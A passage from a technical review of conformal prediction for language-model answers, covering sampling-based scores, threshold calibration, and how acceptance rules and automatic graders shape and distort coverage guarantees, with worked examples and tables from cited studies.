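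Frequencies from so few samples have many ties, which make the threshold coarse. Su and colleagues therefore added two terms to separate tied answers. Writing $F(a)$ for the share of samples that give answer $a$, their score is

$$s(x, a) = -F(a) + \lambda_1 H(x) - \lambda_2\, S(a, a_{\text{top}}), \qquad H(x) = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{a} F(a) \log F(a).$$

$H$ is the entropy of the answers, which is 0 when they all agree and 1 when they all differ. $S$ is the similarity between the embeddings of $a$ and the top answer, and is omitted when $a$ is the top answer. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ come from a validation set.

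Su and colleagues count distinct strings without grouping them, so the similarity term does some of the work of grouping. In the Berlin Wall example, suppose that the similarity to "November 9, 1989" is 0.95 for the reference wording, 0.7 for "1989" and 0.4 for "1990", and that $\lambda_2$ is 0.25. Leaving out the entropy term, which is the same for all four strings, gives these scores:

| Answer | Frequency | Similarity to top answer | Score without entropy |
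|---|---|---|---|
| "1989" | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.475 |
| "November 9, 1989" | 0.4 | none | −0.400 |
| "9 November 1989" | 0.1 | 0.95 | −0.338 |
| "1990" | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.300 |

The reference wording moves up from fourth place to third, past the false answer. But "1989" also overtakes the top answer, whose score includes no credit for similarity to itself. Coverage would still hold, but a large $\lambda_2$ could make the ranking worse.

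Wang, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *ConU*, wanted a closer link between the score and correctness. They group the samples by meaning first. With $G$ groups $c_1, \dots, c_G$, the uncertainty of an answer $a$ is

$$U(a) = 1 - \lambda F(a) - (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} S(a, c_g)\,F(c_g),$$

where $F(a)$ is now the frequency of the whole group and $S$ is a similarity score from a separate model. An answer does well if its own group is large, or if it resembles other large groups. The score of a calibration question is the uncertainty of one particular sample, the correct answer most similar to the reference. For a new question, the set contains every sampled answer whose uncertainty is at or below the threshold.

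For the Berlin Wall groups, take $\lambda = 0.5$ and similarities of 0.7 between the full date and "1989", 0.4 between the full date and "1990", and 0.6 between the two years. The full date then scores 0.62, "1989" scores 0.72 and "1990" scores 0.80, which is the same order as ranking by frequency. The similarity term has little influence because it is divided by $G$. Since the frequencies add up to 1, the term can contribute at most $(1-\lambda)/G$, or one sixth in this example, and this limit shrinks as the answers scatter across more groups.

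### What later work changed

Two methods from 2026 use similarity, where they use it at all, to form the groups and leave it out of the basic score. They also drop ConU's assumption that every question has at least one correct answer among its samples. Mouzouni keeps only the rank. Azizi adds up the frequencies of the groups ahead of the acceptable one:

$$s_{\text{cum}}(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{r-1} F(c_{(j)}),$$

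where $r$ is the rank of the group that matches the reference. With raw strings, the Berlin Wall question scores $0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9$. After the date formats merge, it scores 0.

The cumulative score reflects how often the top answer was sampled, which a rank does not. A correct runner-up has rank 2 whether the top answer appeared in nine of ten samples or only four, but its cumulative score is 0.9 in the first case and 0.4 in the second. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore add the runner-up only in the second case, where the samples are more evenly spread across answers.

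Mouzouni defines a similar score that also includes the frequency of the acceptable group. If all ten samples give the correct answer, this score is 1, the worst possible value and the same as for an answer that never appeared, while Azizi's score is 0.

Azizi also lets the threshold depend on the question. The method, called CAELUM, first has the model write several clarified versions of the question, then samples answers to each. Disagreement between versions suggests that the question is ambiguous, as with "What is the capital of South Africa?", which has three valid answers depending on the branch of government. Disagreement among the answers to a single version suggests that the model doesn't know. With $U_{\text{ale}}$ for the first kind of disagreement and $U_{\text{epi}}$ for the second, a group enters the set if the groups ahead of it have a combined frequency of at most

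$$\min\{\hat\tau\,(1 + U_{\text{ale}}(x) + \lambda\, U_{\text{epi}}(x)),\; 1\}.$$

The threshold $\hat\tau$ comes from calibration scores divided by the same weight, and a separate batch of questions determines $\lambda$. If $\hat\tau$ is 0.4 and the weight is 1, the set for the Berlin Wall question contains only the full date. If the weight is 1.5, the limit rises to 0.6 and the set also includes "1989".

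Su and colleagues treat uncertainty the opposite way. When the sampled answers to a question are scattered, their entropy term makes every answer score worse, so fewer of them pass. This gives smaller sets for questions the model probably can't answer, while CAELUM includes more answers for them. Both approaches can reach the same average coverage, but someone who mostly asks hard questions would be better served by CAELUM. Treating the two kinds of uncertainty separately does little for set size, however, as Azizi found similar average sizes when the weight included only $U_{\text{ale}}$.

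Mouzouni compared three scores on identical samples, which rules out most explanations other than the score for a difference in results. The target coverage was 90%, and each cell gives the measured coverage and the average set size.

| Model and benchmark | Rank | 1 minus frequency | Cumulative frequency, randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 95.6%, 1.00 | 95.2%, 1.00 | 97.6%, 1.15 |
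| GPT-4.1-nano, GSM8K | 95.0%, 1.35 | 92.4%, 1.02 | 96.8%, 1.61 |
| GPT-4.1, MMLU | 83.8%, 1.11 | 84.0%, 1.13 | 84.0%, 1.13 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, MMLU | 71.2%, 1.17 | 72.0%, 1.20 | 72.0%, 1.20 |

On MMLU the scores hardly differ, and all of them miss the target because the samples often contain no acceptable answer. The only large difference is for GPT-4.1-nano, a smaller model, on GSM8K. Its top answer is right for almost exactly 90% of the questions, so the rank threshold has to rise from one answer to two. The plain frequency score has finer steps, so it reaches the target with barely more than one answer per question. Mouzouni still prefers the rank because a threshold of 2 clearly means that the set contains the top two answers.

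Other work has added steps before calibration. Ashby, Nguyen and Luo, in *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, review 106 studies of conformal methods for language models, including SConU, an extension of ConU. To handle new questions that come from a different source than the calibration questions, SConU tests whether the model's uncertainty about a new question is unusually high compared with the calibration questions, and filters out the outliers before building any sets. On MMLU, SConU's coverage was about 9.5 points above the 90% target, so it was more cautious than the target required.

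### Calibrating when to stop

An earlier method calibrates the sampling itself. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, build the set one answer at a time, starting from an empty set:

1. Sample a new answer.
2. Reject it if its estimated quality is below a threshold $\lambda_2$.
3. Reject it if its similarity to an answer already in the set is above a threshold $\lambda_1$.
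4. Otherwise add it to the set, and stop if the confidence score of the whole set has reached a threshold $\lambda_3$.

If the confidence score never reaches the required threshold, sampling ends after 20 answers. The quality of an answer is the probability the model assigned to its text, adjusted for length because longer texts have lower probabilities. The method therefore can't be used with a model that provides only text, unless the user substitutes another measure of quality. For the confidence score, Quach and colleagues tried the quality of the best answer in the set, the sum of the answers' qualities, and the number of samples taken.

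A simple case shows why a stopping rule can guarantee coverage. If every sample were acceptable with the same known probability $p$, independently of the others, all $k$ samples would fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. For $p = 0.3$ and a tolerated miss rate of 10%, seven samples would be enough. In practice, $p$ is unknown and varies between questions, so Quach and colleagues use labelled questions to find thresholds that work.

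With three thresholds there is no single list of scores to sort. Quach and colleagues instead use a procedure called Learn Then Test, which tries many combinations of thresholds and treats each as a hypothesis to reject. The hypothesis is that the true miss rate of the combination is above the tolerated rate $\varepsilon$. If the combination misses $m$ of the $n$ calibration questions, the p-value is

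$$P(\text{Binomial}(n, \varepsilon) \le m),$$

the probability of so few misses if the true rate were exactly $\varepsilon$. With 100 questions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, four misses give a p-value of 2.4% and five give 5.8%. A single combination would therefore pass at the 5% level with four misses but not with five. Testing many combinations requires a correction, since one of them might pass by luck. Among those that pass, the procedure chooses the one with the best balance between small sets and few unnecessary samples.

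With a confidence of, say, 95%, the long-run coverage of the chosen thresholds is at least $1-\varepsilon$. This guarantee is stronger than one that holds only on average over calibration sets, so the method has to be more cautious in choosing thresholds. Sometimes no combination of thresholds passes, and the method then returns no sets for any question.

The rejection rules keep the sets small, but they can also discard the answer needed for coverage. Quach and colleagues measure similarity with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. "9 November 1989" shares two of its three words in order with "November 9, 1989", so their similarity is 0.67. It has the same similarity to "8 November 1989", so no value of the threshold $\lambda_1$ can separate the duplicate from the different date. If the false date came first, a threshold below 0.67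 would reject the correct one as a copy. Calibration counts such losses as misses and so avoids thresholds that cause too many of them, but the sets are then larger than they would be with a better measure of similarity.

Quach and colleagues tested the method on TriviaQA, sampling from LLaMA-13B and accepting only exact matches. The average miss rate over 100 trials never exceeded the tolerated rate. Across a range of tolerated rates, the two confidence scores based on model probabilities gave sets that were on average less than half as large as those from counting samples.

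Later methods simplified the calibration. Ashby and colleagues describe one, generative prediction sets, that predicts how many samples a question needs before an acceptable answer appears and calibrates that number. It replaces three thresholds with this one quantity and can abstain on a single hard question instead of failing on every question.

### Does access to model probabilities help?

A model's probabilities ought to contain more information than a handful of samples. Ashby and colleagues expected methods that use them to have more accurate coverage and smaller sets, and found the opposite. They selected published results on common benchmarks and computed the mean absolute coverage error,

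$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\hat c_i - c_i|,$$

where $c_i$ is the target in setting $i$ and $\hat c_i$ is the coverage achieved. Two experiments with a 90% target that reach 88% and 93% have an error of 2.5 points. Methods without access to probabilities had a moderately lower error, much less undercoverage and smaller average sets. Their coverage exceeded the target slightly more often or by slightly more.

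These results came from different papers with different models and calibration sets, and about 60% of the tasks had a fixed list of answers. Su and colleagues offer a more controlled comparison, though with an older model. They ran all the methods on Llama-2-13B and ignored the model's probabilities when testing their own method. The second dataset, WebQuestions, contains questions people typed into a search engine. Each cell again gives coverage and average set size.

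| Dataset and target | *API Is Enough* (samples only) | *Conformal Language Modeling* (probabilities) | Standard split conformal (probabilities) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 80% | 80.1%, 2.19 | 80.2%, 2.29 | 80.3%, 2.25 |
| TriviaQA, 70% | 70.3%, 1.08 | 70.1%, 1.28 | 70.3%, 1.21 |
| WebQuestions, 65% | 65.1%, 5.33 | 65.3%, 4.54 | 65.1%, 4.61 |
| WebQuestions, 50% | 50.3%, 1.06 | 50.1%, 1.27 | 50.2%, 1.39 |

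Coverage is within half a percentage point of the target in every case, so the methods differ only in set size. The sampling method has the smallest sets in three of the four rows. It has the largest sets on WebQuestions with a 65% target, perhaps because higher coverage requires including rare answers, whose frequencies in a small sample are mostly noise.

Ashby and colleagues suggest that the probabilities are unreliable because language models tend to be overconfident, especially after being trained as chat assistants. They add that a token's probability partly reflects word choice, while repeated sampling shows whether the meaning is stable. Both points could explain larger sets, but they explain undercoverage less convincingly because the rank argument holds for any score. If methods that use probabilities do miss their coverage targets more often, a likelier cause is a mismatch between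 the calibration and test questions, or chance in small experiments.

The ranking of individual methods is also less clear than the averages. On TriviaQA with a 90% target, COPU, which does use probabilities, produced the smallest sets in the review, and ConU came second. But COPU adds the reference answer to the candidates when the model fails to produce it, an advantage that no real user has.

Having only a model's text, without its probabilities, seems to be a small disadvantage. But most of the evidence comes from open models, which made up 81% of the 224 models tested in the studies that Ashby and colleagues reviewed. Companies that hide their models' probabilities were poorly represented, and none of the models came from Anthropic.

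## The acceptance rule decides what is guaranteed

Every conformal method for sampled text needs an acceptance rule to decide which answers to its calibration questions are acceptable. The proof of the coverage guarantee puts almost no restrictions on this rule and doesn't require it to match human judgment. Coverage will reach the target as measured by the rule, whether the rule is exact match, a language model's judgment or something absurd.

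### Why the proof works for any rule

Write $A(x, a) = 1$ if the rule accepts answer $a$ to question $x$, and 0 otherwise. The rule enters the calibration only through the score of each labelled question,

$$S_i = \min\{s(x_i, a) : A(x_i, a) = 1\},$$

which is infinite if the rule accepts none of the candidates. The rank argument then needs the scores $S_1, \dots, S_{n+1}$ to be exchangeable, and they are exchangeable whenever the same rule applies to every question. If the threshold is finite, the set for a new question contains an answer with $A(x, a) = 1$ at least 90% of the time, for a 90% target. A rule that accepted every answer with an even number of letters would get the same guarantee.

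The acceptance rule can vary even for the same question. Quach and colleagues draw each question's acceptance function at random together with the question, because the function may depend on a reference that a particular annotator wrote. With another annotator's reference, it might accept different answers. The guarantee averages over this variation along with the other sources of randomness.

As with the score function, the developer has to fix the rule before calibration and can't keep whichever rule gives the smallest sets on the calibration questions. Azizi allows tuning the matching rule on a separate batch of questions, but not on the calibration or test questions.

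When the system is in use, nobody applies the acceptance rule to a new question, because the question has no reference answer. The guarantee is about whether the rule would accept the set if a reference answer were available. A user can't tell when the rule would wrongly accept the set they receive.

### Two rules applied to the same sets

Suppose a developer calibrates with rule $A$ and an evaluator later checks the same prediction sets with rule $B$. Each set contains an answer that satisfies both rules' demands for coverage, only $A$'s, only $B$'s, or neither's. Call the shares of sets covered under both rules, under $A$ only and under $B$ only $p_{\text{both}}$, $p_{A\text{ only}}$ and $p_{B\text{ only}}$. Then

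$$\text{cov}_A = p_{\text{both}} + p_{A\text{ only}}, \qquad \text{cov}_B = p_{\text{both}} + p_{B\text{ only}},$$

and subtracting the first equation from the second gives

$$\text{cov}_B = \text{cov}_A - p_{A\text{ only}} + p_{B\text{ only}}.$$

This identity holds for any sets, however they were made. The conformal guarantee puts a lower limit on $\text{cov}_A$ but does not bound the other two terms. It therefore implies only that rule $B$ has coverage of at least $1 - \alpha - p_{A\text{ only}}$, and estimating $p_{A\text{ only}}$ requires applying both rules to a sample of sets.

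In a hypothetical example, a method calibrated with semantic match produces 1,000 prediction sets, of which 900 contain a semantic match and 600 contain an exact match. If every exact match is also a semantic match, 600 sets satisfy both rules, 300 satisfy only semantic match, none satisfy only exact match and 100 satisfy neither. Semantic coverage is 90% and exact-match coverage is $90\% - 30\% + 0\% = 60\%$.

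Exact-match coverage can lie anywhere from zero to the semantic coverage, because the guarantee does not fix the 300. If the dataset stored every answer as a date with the day first and the model always put the month first, all 900 semantic matches could fail exact match, and exact-match coverage would be zero. If the answers were single option letters, the two rules might never disagree, and exact-match coverage would be 90%.

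The last term is usually small but not always zero. Because the SQuAD script deletes punctuation, it would count "15" as an exact match for "1.5", which a good semantic matcher would reject. If 20 of the 600 exact matches were accidents of this kind, in sets with no semantic match, 580 sets would satisfy both rules, 320 would satisfy only semantic match, and 20 would satisfy only exact match. Exact-match coverage would still be $90\% - 32\% + 2\% = 60\%$, so the two totals alone don't determine how often the rules disagree.

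When a set's members are groups of answers, an evaluator also has to decide whether to count every wording in a group or only the one shown to the user. In the Berlin Wall example, the group for the full date holds "November 9, 1989" four times and "9 November 1989" once, and the user sees only the more frequent wording. The exact match is the wording the user doesn't see, so counting every wording gives higher exact-match coverage than counting only those shown.

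### Calibrating on exact match instead

A developer who wants a guarantee about exact match can use exact match as the acceptance rule during calibration. If every exact match is also a semantic match, any set that contains an exact match contains a semantic match. Semantic coverage is then at least as high as exact-match coverage, so the guarantee holds for both.

The price is larger sets. Exact match accepts fewer candidates, so the best acceptable candidate for each question can only have the same score or a worse one. The threshold is then at least as high, and every new question gets at least as many answers. Suppose that the 1,000 sets above each contained the two most frequent wordings, and that longer sets would have given these results:

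| Most answers allowed in a set | Sets with a semantic match | Sets with an exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 900 | 600 |
| 3 | 915 | 640 |
| 4 | 920 | 660 |
| All sampled answers | 920 | 670 |

To reach 65% exact-match coverage, the method must allow four answers instead of two, which raises semantic coverage by only two percentage points. It cannot reach 90% because the model never generated the reference string for 330 questions.

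With a small calibration set, a few awkward references can make the coverage target unreachable. Mouzouni shows that the threshold becomes infinite once the number of calibration questions without an acceptable sample reaches $(n+1)\alpha$. For 99 calibration questions and a 90% target, that number is 10. Ten questions whose references use an unusual date format could therefore be enough, even if the model gave the correct date every time.

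Quach and colleagues nevertheless stayed within their tolerated miss rates on TriviaQA with exact match as the acceptance rule. It probably helped that TriviaQA lists aliases for many answers and that the prompt included 32 worked examples, which showed the model how the dataset writes its answers.

### The rules in use

The studies that report coverage figures use very different acceptance rules. The last column of this table gives a mistake that could result from each rule.

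| Study and task | An answer is acceptable if | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Quach and colleagues, TriviaQA | it equals a reference once articles, capitals and punctuation are gone | rejects a correct date in another format |
| Quach and colleagues, news summaries | its ROUGE-L score against a human summary is at least 0.35 | accepts a summary that names the wrong person |
| Quach and colleagues, chest X-ray reports | a labelling model finds the same 14 labels in it as in a radiologist's report | accepts the right finding in the wrong place |
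| Mouzouni, GSM8K | its final number equals the answer key | accepts the right number from faulty reasoning |
| Mouzouni, MMLU and film recommendations | its chosen option equals the answer key | accepts a lucky guess |
| Mouzouni, HumanEval (programming) | the code passes the unit tests | accepts code that fails on untested inputs |
| Mouzouni, TruthfulQA | GPT-4.1 judges it correct without seeing a reference | accepts a plausible falsehood |
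| Azizi, six question-answering datasets | it passes any of seven tests of shared text or similar embeddings | accepts the day before the right date |
| Xu and colleagues, six datasets | a combination of three models judges it correct against the reference | accepts an error that the models share |

Coverage of 90% means something different in each row. On GSM8K it means the set contains the right number, while on news summaries it means the set contains a summary that shares enough words with a human one.

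ROUGE-L compares only words and their order, so it is a poor guide to whether a summary is true. Suppose the human summary is "Police arrested two men after a fire at a warehouse in Leeds". "Police arrested two women after a fire at a school in Leeds" has two errors, but it shares ten of its twelve words in order, so it scores 0.83 and passes easily. "Officers detained a pair following a blaze at a Leeds warehouse" is accurate, but it scores 0.348 and just misses the cut-off of 0.35. Quach and colleagues chose the cut-off by checking examples by hand, which should make it reasonable for typical summaries from their model but can't prevent mistakes like these two.

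A second rule, with a ROUGE-L cut-off of 0.4, applies to individual sentences and supports a separate guarantee for those the method highlights as reliable. The guarantee for whole summaries requires at least one summary in the set to pass, while the guarantee for highlighted sentences requires every one to pass. A lenient rule makes both guarantees easier to meet.

The ROUGE-L example supports Xu and colleagues' objection that acceptance rules may let through incomplete or misleading answers. But their own method, which decides whether a model should answer at all, has the same weakness. It guarantees a minimum probability that an answer is correct when the model gives one, but correctness is determined by GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and HHEM-2.1-Open, a hallucination-detection model. Any conformal guarantee about free text depends on some acceptance rule, so the objection is about how often a particular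 rule is wrong.

### A rule with seven tests

Azizi gives unusually full details of a matching rule. It applies seven tests in order and accepts an answer as soon as one succeeds:

1. After conversion to lower case and removal of punctuation, the answer contains the reference or the reference contains the answer.
2. The same is true after removing accents and standardising special characters.
3. For short answers, a whole word matches once plural endings are gone.
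4. An answer of at most six tokens contains a single matching token.
5. The ROUGE-L score is above 0.15.
6. The Jaccard similarity (the number of distinct words that the two texts share, divided by the number that appear in either) is above 0.25.
7. The cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is higher for texts that the embedding model treats as more alike, is above 0.4.

The first six tests check each group's representative wording and then every other answer in the group. The seventh checks only the representative wording.

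For the Berlin Wall question, the first test accepts "1989" because the reference "9 November 1989" contains it. The false answer "8 November 1989" passes the fifth test with a ROUGE-L score of 0.67, if an earlier test hasn't already accepted it. One shared word is enough to pass the fifth test when the reference has three words and the answer has up to ten. For example, "East Germany opened the border on 4 November 1990" shares only "November" with the reference, but it scores 0.17 and passes.

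The seventh test is looser than the step that forms the groups. Two answers join the same group only if their similarity is at least 0.7, but the test matches an answer to the reference at any similarity above 0.4. The rule can therefore count an answer as equivalent to the reference even when the grouping step would put the two in different groups.

An odd reference answer can make a rule like this fail. The accepted answers in PopQA, a dataset of questions about people, places and works of varying popularity, include an alias that consists only of a flag emoji. Removing special characters turns this alias into an empty string, which matches any answer because every answer contains it. Azizi found that this affected only six of 10,520 verdicts and left the main coverage figures unchanged.

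To look for wrongly rejected answers, Azizi had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite recheck all 4,118 cases in which no sampled answer matched the reference. This judge labeled 168 of them as matches, which raised the share of questions with a match by up to five percentage points, depending on the model and dataset. A second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labeled only 73 of those 168 as matches. The two judges' labels agreed in 97.4% of all the cases, mostly because nearly all were clear non-matches.

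This audit measures only one of the two kinds of disagreement in the identity above, answers that the judge accepts and the seven tests reject. Nobody rechecked the roughly 6,400 cases that the tests accepted, which are likely to contain most of the errors because cut-offs were as low as 0.15. Azizi acknowledges that the tests can accept false answers and that a higher match rate doesn't show that a matcher is better.

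### The same answers with a different encoder

An experiment in the same paper shows how much the acceptance rule alone can change the results. Azizi reused the answers that Qwen3-8B, an open model, had already given to questions from three datasets, and kept the same numerical cut-offs and the same split between calibration and test questions. He changed only the encoder, the model that turns texts into embeddings, which affects the grouping, the uncertainty estimates and the seventh test. Each table cell gives coverage and average set size for a 90% target. AmbigQA includes questions with more than one reasonable interpretation.

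| Encoder | TriviaQA | AmbigQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 (default) | 81.1%, 1.82 | 66.7%, 1.30 | 53.3%, 1.74 |
| all-MiniLM-L12-v2 | 76.7%, 2.02 | 61.7%, 1.55 | 52.7%, 2.13 |
| bge-large-en-v1.5 | 93.3%, 1.28 | 88.3%, 1.00 | 72.7%, 1.65 |
| e5-large-v2 | 100%, 1.00 | 100%, 1.00 | 100%, 1.00 |

With e5-large-v2, coverage is perfect and every set contains a single group. This is the best possible result on coverage and set size, the two usual measures of a conformal method. But Qwen3-8B was no better at answering the PopQA questions than when coverage was 53.3%.

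This happens because different encoders use the similarity scale differently. At the fixed cut-off of 0.7, e5-large-v2 grouped all the answers to a question together as equivalent, which explains the set size of 1.00.

The rise in coverage, however, must come from additional matches under the seventh test, not from merging. The first six tests check every answer in every group, so the grouping doesn't affect whether a question has a match under them. A better ranking couldn't have raised coverage either, because the TriviaQA sets built with the default encoder already covered every test question that had a match. The seventh test's cut-off of 0.4 is even easier to pass than the 0.7 for grouping, so an encoder that rates almost any two short answers as similar will match almost any answer to the reference.

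The experiment shows that a cut-off doesn't transfer from one encoder to another. Even the two encoders that gave sensible results had different coverage on TriviaQA, 73 of the 90 test questions for one and 69 for the other. The experiment doesn't show that e5-large-v2 is a bad encoder, since a higher cut-off might have made it work well.

Coverage and set size did not reveal the problem, but another measure partly did. Azizi also measured how well the model's uncertainty identifies questions without a match, using the probability that a randomly chosen question without a match has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen question with one. Guessing gives 0.5. On TriviaQA, the probability fell from 0.709 with the default encoder to 0.519 with bge-large-en-v1.5, which suggests that the new matches had little to do with correctness. But on AmbigQA it rose, and with e5-large-v2 it is undefined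 because every question has a match.

Tuning the cut-offs on separate questions would preserve the guarantee, but the developer would also need a sensible criterion for the tuning. Choosing the encoder with the highest match rate, for example, would select e5-large-v2 on all three datasets, and the resulting guarantee would be valid but useless.

### Do grouping errors only make the sets larger?

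In the e5-large-v2 result, the worst grouping gave the smallest sets, which is a counterexample to Mouzouni's claim that grouping errors only enlarge the sets. Mouzouni also argues that these errors leave coverage intact. If both claims were true, careless grouping would be inefficient but safe. Whether coverage remains meaningful depends on how the labels are made.

The model in the earlier example answers "1990" 40% of the time and splits the correct date evenly between two formats. Suppose its ten samples match these proportions exactly and the user sees the most frequent wording in each group.

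| Grouping | A group is acceptable if | Rank of first acceptable group | Wording shown for the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date formats merged (correct) | the wording shown is right | 1 | a full date |
| Nothing merged | the wording shown is right | 2 | "1990" |
| Everything merged | any answer in it is right | 1 | "1990" |
| Everything merged | the wording shown is right | none | "1990" |

The second row shows the error Mouzouni has in mind. Splitting the correct answer moves it down the ranking, and the method compensates with a larger set. In the third row, the single merged group counts as a success even though the user sees a false date. Mouzouni's score works this way because it is the rank of the group containing an acceptable answer.

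In the last row, the label comes from the wording and doesn't depend on the grouping, so the method counts the question as a miss. If enough calibration questions are missed this way, the threshold rises and the sets get larger, or the target becomes unreachable. With labels of this kind, the claim is close to correct, because grouping errors can't make a false answer count as covered.

In the experiment on two multiple-choice tasks, removing the grouping step made the sets larger, as the claim predicts. This result is not conclusive, because removing the step only splits answers that belong together. The experiment did not test the effect of merging answers that should stay apart.

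The claim is hardest to support on TruthfulQA, because the same GPT-4.1 labels formed the groups and determined which group was acceptable. If GPT-4.1, acting as the judge, marked a false answer correct, that answer joined the "correct" group and counted towards coverage. A judge that marked every answer correct would put all ten answers to each question in one acceptable group, giving 100% coverage with one group per set. On benchmarks with independent answer keys, the same judge marked many wrong answers correct.

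For GPT-4.1's answers on TruthfulQA, coverage was 97.6% with an average set size of 1.00. Mouzouni says that this result holds only under the judge's criterion for correctness, and that the judge graded answers from its own model without reference answers. The claim about larger sets can't be tested on this dataset because there are no labels to check the judge's grades against.

To check whether GPT-4.1 favours its own answers, Mouzouni had it judge two models from other companies. Coverage was similar, at 96.1% for Llama 4 Maverick and 96.6% for Mistral Small. But it was easier to achieve, because these models required a threshold of two groups, while GPT-4.1's sets contained only the top group. Neither model's answers formed more than two groups on any question, so the sets included every answer, and a question counted as covered if the judge approved any one of the ten.

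A fairer comparison is how often the top group was acceptable on the calibration questions, which was about 97% for GPT-4.1 and 85% for each of the others. GPT-4.1 may be more truthful, or the judge may score its style more highly, and the judge's own labels aren't enough to tell which.

Using the same source for groups and labels matters less when that source is reliable. On HumanEval, the unit tests also provide both, but they run the code instead of estimating whether it looks right. On GSM8K, a program extracts the final number for grouping and compares it with the answer key. If the program misreads a number, it usually marks a right answer wrong, since a misread number seldom equals the key. These errors are conservative because they lower the measured coverage or enlarge the sets.

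Mouzouni recommends three checks on any grouping method. The first regroups random resamples of the answers and requires a score of at least 0.8 on the adjusted Rand index, a measure of agreement between groupings that is 1 when they are identical. The second changes the similarity cut-off slightly and checks that the same group still comes first. A method that merges all the answers would pass both, because it produces the same single group every time. The third check would expose it, because a person reads a sample of the groups and decides whether the answers in each one mean the same thing.

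## How often automatic scores disagree with human judgement

An acceptance rule makes a wrong rejection when it rejects an answer that a person would accept, and a wrong acceptance when it accepts one that a person would reject. Exact match makes mostly wrong rejections, while a language model that judges answers without a reference makes mostly wrong acceptances. Wrong acceptances are more dangerous for a coverage guarantee because the rule then counts false answers as successes.

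An error rate depends on its denominator. Suppose a person accepts 70 of 100 answers, and a rule rejects 14 of those 70 but accepts 3 of the other 30. The rule and the person agree on 83 answers, but the wrong-rejection rate is 14/70, or 20%, and the wrong-acceptance rate is 3/30, or 10%. Some researchers instead report recall, here the share of acceptable answers that the rule accepts (80%), and precision, the share of the rule's accepted answers that are acceptable (56 of 59, or 95%).

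### Exact match on free text

*Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) reports over 23,000 human ratings of SQuAD answers that exact match had rejected. Raters accepted an answer if it gave at least as much relevant information as the reference and added nothing misleading or superfluous. They accepted 55% of these answers, including "0.5–1.4 m" where the reference was "50–140 cm".

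Although these systems copied their answers from a passage, human scoring raised the accuracy of the best one, LUKE, from 89.8% to 96.8%, and that of the older BiDAF from 71.6% to 83.3%. With a 90% coverage target, LUKE's prediction sets averaged 11.3 answers when calibrated on the SQuAD references alone, but 4.3 when calibration also counted answers that raters had found equivalent.

The gap grew when language models began to answer from memory. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, had people re-score the answers of twelve systems to 301 questions from NQ-Open, a benchmark of factual questions. Two annotators with access to a search engine judged each answer without seeing which system had produced it, and a third settled their disagreements. These are four of the twelve systems:

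| System | Exact match | Human judgement | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples in the prompt | 12.6% | 71.4% | 58.8 |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples in the prompt | 33.9% | 75.8% | 41.9 |
| EMDR² (searches Wikipedia) | 53.2% | 73.1% | 19.9 |
| DPR (searches Wikipedia) | 45.9% | 58.8% | 12.9 |

Adding examples to the prompt raised InstructGPT's exact-match accuracy by 21 points but its human-judged accuracy by only 4, so most of the apparent improvement was in format. EMDR² had the highest exact-match score of the twelve systems, but human judges rated InstructGPT with examples highest. The rankings by exact match and human judgement had a Kendall's tau of only 0.23, where 1 means the rankings are identical and around 0 means they are unrelated. This is strong evidence against the argument in *Quasar* that scores that are too low can still rank systems correctly.

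Kamalloo's team also sorted the 493 wrongly rejected answers by cause:

- About 50% meant the same as the reference but used different words, such as "B. R. Ambedkar" for "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar", or placed the reference inside a full sentence.
- About 21% answered questions with many valid answers, of which the dataset listed only some.
- About 15% were more or less detailed than the reference, such as "1960" for "July 4, 1960".
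- Most of the rest, about 14%, came from ambiguous questions and wrong references. The dataset gives "K'iche" as the largest ethnic group in Mexico, where the correct answer is "Mestizos". The question of when the next episode of a television series airs has a different answer every week.

Listing aliases for correct answers considerably reduces the disagreement between string matching and human judgement. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) compares the two methods for five systems on two datasets. It reports differences of 5 to 20 points on Natural Questions, where the ranking of the systems also changed. On TriviaQA, which lists many aliases, the differences were at most 5 points and the ranking stayed the same.

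The gap persists in newer models. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open models on four datasets that provide a passage with each question. Mixtral 8x7B matched the reference exactly on 0.1% of questions from DROP, a dataset that requires arithmetic, but a model judge accepted 60.6% of its answers. On Quoref, where most answers are names, Llama 3.1 70B matched the reference exactly on 61.0% of questions, and the judge accepted 89.7% of its answers.

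People then graded 1,288 of these models' answers. The correlation between their verdicts and exact match was only 0.22, but this probably understates how well the two agree. Llama 3.1 70B had no exact matches in the human-graded sample, which would be almost impossible in a random sample given its scores on the full datasets. The sample seems to have left out the questions that this model answered in the expected form.

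Ho and colleagues also discarded 39 of their 200 sampled questions because the reference answer was wrong. A rule that compares answers with a wrong reference can be right only by accident.

### Option letters and parsed numbers

Exact match is almost always right when the answer has one standard form and a program can find it reliably. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), a study of medical questions about images, compares string matching with the judge model GPT-5-mini on 128,613 answers to closed questions and finds that they agreed on 97.9%. A person checked 150 of the 2,682 disagreements and sided with the judge in 91.3% of them. If both methods were right wherever they agreed, string matching was wrong about 1.9% of the time and the judge about 0.2%.

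Checkers for mathematics also rarely accept wrong answers, but they reject more correct ones. These programs parse the final expression and test whether it equals the reference. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) measures two of them on four datasets, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the truth. Their precision rounded to 1.00, but their recall ranged from 0.78 to 0.95, so they rejected 5% to 22% of correct answers. *TinyV* (2025) lists typical causes, such as writing "f(x)=2x" when the reference has a space between the 2 and the x.

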